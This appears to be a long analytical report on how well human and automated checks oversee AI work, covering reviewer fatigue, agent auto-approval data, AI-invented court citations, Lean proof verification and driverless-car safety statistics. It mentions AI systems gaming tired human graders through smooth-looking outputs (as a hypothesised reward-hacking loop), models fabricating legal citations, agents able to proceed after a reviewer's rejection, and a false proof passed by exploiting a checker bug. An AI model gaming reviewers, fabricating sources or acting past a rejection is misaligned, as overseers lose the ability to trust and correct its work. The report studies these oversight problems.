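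People may also lose the skill they need to check AI's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on fading skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use automation heavily, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. That experiment is weak support, because lower connectivity while using a tool doesn't necessarily mean people have lost any ability. Much of their evidence about agents comes from developers' own accounts. For example, experienced developers often assume an agent will follow its plan.

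Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers may count a user's approval as success and train the next model on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. This would be reward hacking with a person as the grader. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't report having observed it.

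### Whether a human check improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

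How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed AI, the two together did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when AI outperformed people, they did worse than AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

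These experiments used systems much weaker than today's, and in most of them a person decided each case with the AI's advice. They don't measure how well people supervise an agent through a long job. But they do point to a cost of review that is easy to forget, which is that reviewers sometimes overrule a right answer. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *k* of its errors, and changes a share *f* of its right answers to wrong ones. The review improves accuracy only if

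*k* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

If a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 20. But if the same reviewer also changes 6% of the 950 right answers to wrong ones, that adds 57 errors, and accuracy falls from 95% to 91.3%. The review improves accuracy only if the reviewer changes fewer than 2.1% of the right answers. If the system were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, that limit would be 0.2%. As a system improves, reviewers therefore need to overrule it less readily, though they can't correct any errors if they never overrule it.

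Whether checking improves accuracy depends on the kind of check. Looking up whether a court case exists will hardly ever turn a good citation into a bad one, so *f* is close to zero and the check improves accuracy even when errors are rare. Judging whether a loan applicant seems trustworthy is riskier, because a confident reviewer can wrongly trust or wrongly distrust the applicant.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how the display of an agent's actions affects people's ability to verify its work. With the current, wordy display, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. Missing errors makes a review less useful, but a review leads to worse results than no review only when people make wrong corrections.

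### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how people supervise agents. Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

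Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

Approval fatigue could explain the rise in auto-approval, with people tiring of the requests and no longer checking them. Anthropic thinks experienced users have instead changed how they supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The interruptions support Anthropic's view, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less often.

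The extra interruptions are weaker support than they look, though. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step instead. Some of the extra interruptions probably replace those refusals, and people may even object less often overall. Not all interruptions are corrections, either. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, while 17% came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be taking on harder tasks that need more input.

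The figures on auto-approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged at least five a day. People that keen on a coding agent may have trusted it from the start. A better test would be to plant the same errors in the agent's work for new and experienced users. If experienced users caught as many with auto-approval on as new users did by approving each step, they would have changed their method without missing more errors.

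Outside Claude Code, people were less involved in complex work. Anthropic estimated that a person had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. Step-by-step approval is harder to keep up when a task has hundreds of steps. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, so people could have undone most of what they hadn't approved if they noticed a problem.

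Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This saves people's attention if the agent can reliably detect its own uncertainty, but it doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats approval as too narrow an idea of supervision, and discusses monitoring agents, steering them and auditing their work afterwards.

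### Deployment overhang

The same study describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. If that is right, what AI is deployed to do depends more on people's trust than on AI's ability, at least for now.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each better model, which suggests that users were also discovering what existing models could do. Within Anthropic, Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

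Anthropic also compares these turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It adds that the two numbers are not directly comparable, and this is a serious problem because METR measures how long a person would need, while turn length is how long Claude actually ran. An agent that did five hours of human work in 45 minutes would produce exactly this difference with no overhang. A user who needs the agent to succeed nine times in ten would also be right to give it shorter tasks than those it completes only half the time.

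The other evidence could also have a different explanation. People take a while to switch to a new model and find uses for it, so a sudden gain in ability could appear as a gradual rise in use. Interventions at Anthropic fell as Claude succeeded more often, which we would expect if autonomy follows ability. Most use hardly changed, with the median turn staying at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The study makes a reasonable case that some keen users were catching up with what models could do, but it doesn't show how large the gap was.

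Trust may have more influence on which fields use agents at all. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions on Anthropic's platform for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic suggests that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking takes more effort. In those fields, human limits could keep AI out of tasks even if no reviewer refused approval, because nobody would give it the work.

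### Redesigning the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues think companies can make oversight work if they design for the reviewer as carefully as for the agent. They sort their proposals into six groups.

| Group | Example | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Automation bias |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all its changes together | Approval fatigue |
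| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch | Lapses that nobody notices |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Fading skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Tiredness |
| Role design | Reviewers don't gain from approving and have no volume targets | Pressure to say yes |

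Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. But she advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors may avoid this problem if managers reveal them afterwards, so that reviewers know which errors were the agent's own. They might also make reviewers more alert. If 1% of outputs contained a real error and managers planted errors in another 9%, reviewers would face an error rate of 10%. Wolfe's participants missed 16% of targets at that rate, compared with 30% at 1%.

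Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game the measures. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds the more basic requirement that a reviewer's decision must be able to stop the agent. In some systems, the agent can go ahead even after a reviewer records a rejection.

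One objection to the programme is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This difference doesn't rule out adaptation, and Anthropic's data may show some. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because explanations can make people trust an answer more than they should and help only those who have the attention to read them.

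Most of the proposals also take time. If reviewers who used to spend two minutes on each item now spend six, each handles 10 items an hour instead of 30. The company must then employ three times as many reviewers or give its agents less work. Human attention therefore limits how much work AI can be given when review is careful, but hardly limits it when review is careless.

### Invented citations in court filings

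Language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and quotations. Catching a made-up case takes little time or skill. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free online tool for looking up a citation, and another that checks every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million citations. If people left AI's work unchecked mainly because they lacked time or understanding, invented cases should rarely reach a court.

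Unchecked AI errors often reach courts. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. In the best-known one, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six cases that didn't exist. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023.

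*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered".

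The fall may turn out smaller than it looks. The database's total grew by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures imply only about 700 cases from that period, so Charlotin was probably still finding older ones. The counts for recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way. The database also can't include fabrications that nobody noticed. Still, after several years of embarrassing errors, lawyers seem to be using AI more, even as the number of cases falls. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

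Lawyers can't have assumed that invented citations were too rare to matter. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test in which GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case, if each citation were equally likely to be invented. Looking up 20 cases at a minute each would cost about $350 at a large-firm partner's median rate, and less at most firms.

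Courts have mostly responded by punishing the person who signed the filing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the lawyer's brief. She never explained how she had checked it, so the court concluded that she hadn't. Spending $350 on checking to avoid a $2,500 fine would be worthwhile only if the chance of being fined was above 14%, though a damaged reputation would cost a lawyer much more.

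Other penalties vary widely. A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Seventh Circuit panel only reminded a lawyer to take care, though a dissenting judge called for sanctions (UIC Law Library, *Oozing Into the Courts*). Scientific American reports that a lawyer in Alabama promised not to cite made-up cases again, then cited one in the next sentence.

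The Fifth Circuit considered making everyone who files a document certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked the text it generated. It decided that existing duties of accuracy were enough. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a newer rule from another court that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Both approaches let lawyers use AI but hold them responsible for the result.

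Warnings don't seem to be enough. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that such filings have persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Weak incentives are one possible reason. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research on service workers who skipped checking AI's output, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. That explanation fits law less well, since opponents and judges do check filings, but a lawyer whose unchecked work has gone unnoticed several times may not expect them to. Automation bias would explain why the *Mata* lawyers answered doubts about ChatGPT's cases with more text from ChatGPT.

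The errors that remain may be harder to catch. Elrod observes that they are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Nearly all the fabricated quotations in *Fletcher* were of this kind, so a tool that only confirmed each case existed would have missed them. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to concede, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A lawyer has to read a real case to find out whether it supports an argument. At 15 minutes a case, that would take five hours for a brief with 20 citations, and lawyers who skip 20 minutes of lookups are unlikely to do it.

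## Checks that do not rely on a human reader

Mathematicians, unlike lawyers, no longer have to read an argument to find out whether it is sound. In November 2026 they accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read in full, because several computer programs had checked every step.

### How a proof checker works

A proof in a journal leaves out steps that the reader can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the author supplies a formal statement and a formal proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks whether each step follows the rules. The result of this check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

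If the kernel works correctly, people need to inspect only the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind the proof. These can be short even when the proof is very long. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most results. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. At that rate, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would have taken 680 work-years. AI now writes formal proofs much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

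### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of Lean code and a four-page note, with no paper. If each line of that code held ten words, reading it once at 238 words a minute would take about six working years.

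Lean's users certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for their confidence:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it before anyone had a proof to fit it to.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
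- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof. They worked from an export of the bare proof, so malicious code hidden in the files couldn't interfere.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks with Claude Code. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker went through 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

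On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it in five hours, and it passed them all. Andrew Sutherland at MIT got the same result on two machines. At ten words a line, a person could read this version in about 53 hours, though following the argument would take far longer.

All this shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't explain why. To help explain it, Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still left the main inequality dependent on 13 unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem in their own work, but they may have to wait much longer to learn the ideas behind it and use them on other problems.

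### Can people trust the checker?

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed.

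Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, drew a more hopeful lesson in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He explains that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. Kumar's proof had passed a week-old copy of nanoda, and nanoda's bug already had a fix. Lean's developers wrote a fix for the kernel within an hour of the report. Independent checkers therefore reduce the risk, but only if people keep them up to date.

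Lean now also comes with a checker called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, provided standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. Still, a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would get through only if every checker that people ran on it accepted it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

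### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

The bigger remaining risk is that the computer has checked a proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

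A mistake that leaves the statement provable is more dangerous. "Every even prime above 10 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no even primes above 10. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes an error of this kind in an AI translation of a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The original listed the zeros of a function in order of distance from the origin. The translation ordered them by one coordinate instead, which is impossible because there are always further zeros with smaller values of that coordinate. This made the statement's assumptions contradictory. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the proof established nothing about the function.

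Sometimes the code proves less than people assume. Xena found that, of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily think the main theorem was checked. The checks are still valuable. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that came without Lean code.

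How much people must read depends on the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could use a statement that experts had already vetted. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which AI has also proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them. The strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that Lean accepted the proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

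Checking statements can therefore take longer than proving them. Mei and Douglas had formal proofs for 1,142 of the 8,833 equations in their reference work but had verified the statements of only 641. They estimate the human work at two person-months for around 1,000 entries, or about 20 minutes each. Experts chose the conventions and judged the cases that the automatic checks couldn't resolve.

A wrong definition in a shared library would also affect every later result that used it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalising mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

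The written proof may be wrong even when the formal statement beside it is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Lean still certifies the theorem in the code, but someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds may be following an argument that no machine has checked.

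Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, because it covers every ambiguous text anyone could write, and it doesn't measure how often AI mistranslates ordinary papers. An author can usually clear up an ambiguity by saying what she meant.

### Tests and proofs for software

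A software test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Even a program that reads eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. Formal verification instead proves a statement about all the inputs.

Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to make software crash by feeding it unusual inputs.

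People had already written the test programs that feed these inputs to the libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project automatically turned those tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the programs fail. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long.

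The comparison with seL4 overstates the progress. seL4's proof shows that the software does what its specification requires, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a narrower guarantee, that the programs exit normally without a crash or memory error. A library that misread every price in a file could still pass. The guarantee also covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, on a model of one type of chip running Linux.

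People can state the narrow guarantee once and reuse it, though, because "does not crash" means the same thing for every program. To prove that a payroll program pays people correctly, somebody would first have to write down the company's pay rules. Where a published standard exists, somebody has already done that work. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its standard.

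### A rewrite too long to review

Many large programs have no formal specification but have tests. Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude rewrite it in a different language, Rust, in 11 days. The result was more than a million lines of code, which would take about 700 hours to read at ten words a line.

Sumner, who works for Anthropic, explains in his account for Bun (2026) that he wanted to stop a recurring kind of bug. The old language, Zig, required programmers to release each piece of memory exactly once, and they sometimes made mistakes. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many such mistakes.

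The main check was a test suite that worked with either language. It contains a million assertions, each comparing one result with the expected one, according to Sumner (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sumner also had Claude review the code, and he read the agents' output himself. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, blamed Bun's bugs on poor engineering. 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes him asking why such thorough tests had not caught the old bugs. His question is fair for memory errors, which tests can miss. But tests can still show that the new program behaves like the old one in a million known respects, and the Rust compiler catches many of the errors that tests miss. Liu (2026) notes that gaps remain, such as rare combinations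 of events and memory errors that arise when Bun's code and a user's JavaScript call each other.

So far, the rewrite seems to have worked. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Bun's stable release followed on 20 August, 14 weeks after the rewrite. According to the release notes (Bun, 2026), several major components pass 97% of the tests for Node.js, the older system that Bun aims to replace.

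People still had plenty to review. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted the changes proposed by Bun's coding bot that were waiting for a decision. The number rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, an average increase of about 67 a day. Tests can show that a change breaks nothing they cover, but somebody has to decide whether Bun should have it.

### AI reviewers and their blind spots

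An AI reviewer doesn't need a formal statement or a set of tests, so it can work on almost anything. It also saves people a lot of reading. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner began with three of Bun's 1,448 files and had Claude criticise the result twice, in sessions separate from the one that produced it. He then divided the work among 64 agents.

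Liu objects that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, and that no person had read all of it. Using a separate session for the review keeps the reviewer from seeing the writer's reasoning, but Claude may still overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

Mei and Douglas measured how well AI reviewers judge whether a formal statement matches the original mathematics. They used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both older than today's best models. They also tested a combined method, in which one model translates the formal statement back into English and another compares the translation with the original. Programs then try numbers in the formula and look for empty statements. One program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol, and if the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The table gives the results for 471 statements, 289 of them wrong.

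| Check | Wrong statements accepted, out of 289 | Correct statements flagged, out of 182 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 72 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, judging 16 at once | 45 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5, judging one at a time | 28 | 32 |
| Combined method | 5 | 82 |

GPT-5.5 made more mistakes when it judged statements in batches, so AI reviewers can also do worse when they have too much to check at once. The combined method caught 23 more errors than GPT-5.5 alone, but it also flagged 50 more correct statements, each of which a person or a machine then had to recheck. Many of the wrong statements were deliberate alterations or known past errors, so ordinary work would contain a smaller share of wrong statements. On two collections from other researchers, GPT-5.5 accepted 36 wrong statements and the combined method accepted 17.

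A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. About 7 of the 289 wrong statements would get past both Opus and GPT-5.5 if their errors were unrelated, but all 28 that GPT-5.5 missed would get past both if Opus missed them too.

Two of Mei and Douglas's examples suggest that models share blind spots. All the AI reviewers, including models from different developers, approved the statement about the impossible ordering of zeros. They also approved a faithful translation of a false theorem, which a program refuted by finding a counterexample. The second failure is more excusable, because the reviewers had to judge the translation, not the theorem. Mei and Douglas chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common shared errors are. In both cases, though, a simple program that tested something specific caught the error.

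### Tasks with no formal statement

These methods move human work from reading results to deciding what counts as a correct result, which also takes time. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) contrasts laboratory analysers with research agents in medical research, but the point applies much more widely. A laboratory validates an analyser against reference samples and then uses it without rechecking every result, which works because the analyser does the same job each time. A research agent gets a different task with every request, so a good record on earlier tasks is weaker evidence that it will do the next one well.

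Programs can check only some parts of a policy or strategy. Suppose a city has an AI system design a charge for driving into the centre. Programs can check the arithmetic, test the payment software and perhaps prove that no driver will pay twice on one day. They can't prove that traffic will fall by 15%, because that depends on how people respond. Someone could write a formal proof that traffic will fall by that much if drivers react in a certain way, but the city would still have to judge whether they would, or try the charge for a year to find out.

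AI reviewers could look for weak arguments and missing evidence in the plan, but no formal check would catch what they all overlook. They could also check its citations. Lotz and Wenzel report that between a quarter and a half of the citations given by current models with web search point to a real source that doesn't support the claim.

None of these checks would settle whether quieter streets are worth the burden on people who have to drive. Lotz and Wenzel similarly think the importance of a research question remains a matter of expert judgement. The city could write its priorities as a formula and have a program score every plan against it, but residents would then argue about what the formula should prioritize.

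Automatic checks save the most human time when a short statement covers a large amount of work, as with the Riemann hypothesis, or when people can reuse the same statement, as with "does not crash". A city that introduces a driving charge only once gets neither benefit, because deciding what would count as a good charge is a large part of the work.

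## Medicine, driving and weapons: whether a person must decide each case

A city introduces a driving charge only once, but a hospital reads thousands of scans a year and a taxi company can drive millions of miles a week. With that many cases, people can use *statistical testing*, which means judging a system by its error or accident rate instead of reviewing each decision. Errors in driving and medicine can injure people, so a person may stay in charge for legal or moral reasons even when nobody needs to understand the system's decisions.

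### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every case, and no case affects another. The chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* cases without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

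Showing that an error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A clinic that reads 100 scans a day would read that many in 30 days, but it would also need to find out which readings were right.

Road deaths are much rarer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a company would need about 273 million miles without a death to show that its driverless cars do no worse. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND, an American research institute, did the same calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

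Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The correction makes human drivers look about 8% better and raises the mileage needed by about 9%.

A single failure raises the number of cases needed by more than half.

| Failures so far | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles |
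| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 273 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 572 million |

Showing that automated vehicles are even modestly safer than human drivers takes a lot of driving. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show 20% fewer deaths, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

The rule also depends on its assumptions. Suppose a system always fails in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 cases. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 test cases would not include that situation. The tester would then correctly conclude that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, but would not know about the failure, which might be disastrous.

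Failures may also come in clusters. A thousand cars running the same software on the same sunny day provide much less evidence than a thousand independent drivers. Conditions also change as companies update the software and send cars to new cities. Read strictly, the rule would restart the count with every update.

Testers already know something about a car before it goes into service, so that reading is too strict. A safety researcher's post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that they should ask how much the miles add to the confidence they already had. Some of that confidence can come from simulation. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

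### How driverless taxis run

Waymo has run driverless taxis for the public since 2020. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. Software decides when to brake, turn or change lanes, and no person approves those decisions.

A remote person could hardly make each driving decision in time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical signal delay as 0.15 seconds each way for staff in the United States and 0.25 seconds for staff abroad. At 40 miles an hour, a car would travel 5 to 9 metres during the signal's round trip, not counting the person's thinking time.

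When Waymo's software is uncertain about an unusual scene, it can request information or advice from remote staff, which it may then reject. The staff don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so on average less than two minutes of staff time was available for each ride.

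The actual figure may be far lower, but outsiders can't tell. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help. That rate matters for estimating how much human attention a larger fleet would need. Companies also differ in how they use remote staff. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

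Remote advice can make a self-driving car's decisions worse. Markey's report describes a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that a specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

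### Comparing crashes

The largest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of each city. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a separate study by its publisher, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund.

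| | Waymo | IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| All crashes a person would probably report to the police | No headline figure | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | No figure |

The 95% reduction in Waymo's data reflects about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, even with so few crashes. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

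IIHS did its own analysis, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, which left 64 driverless crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

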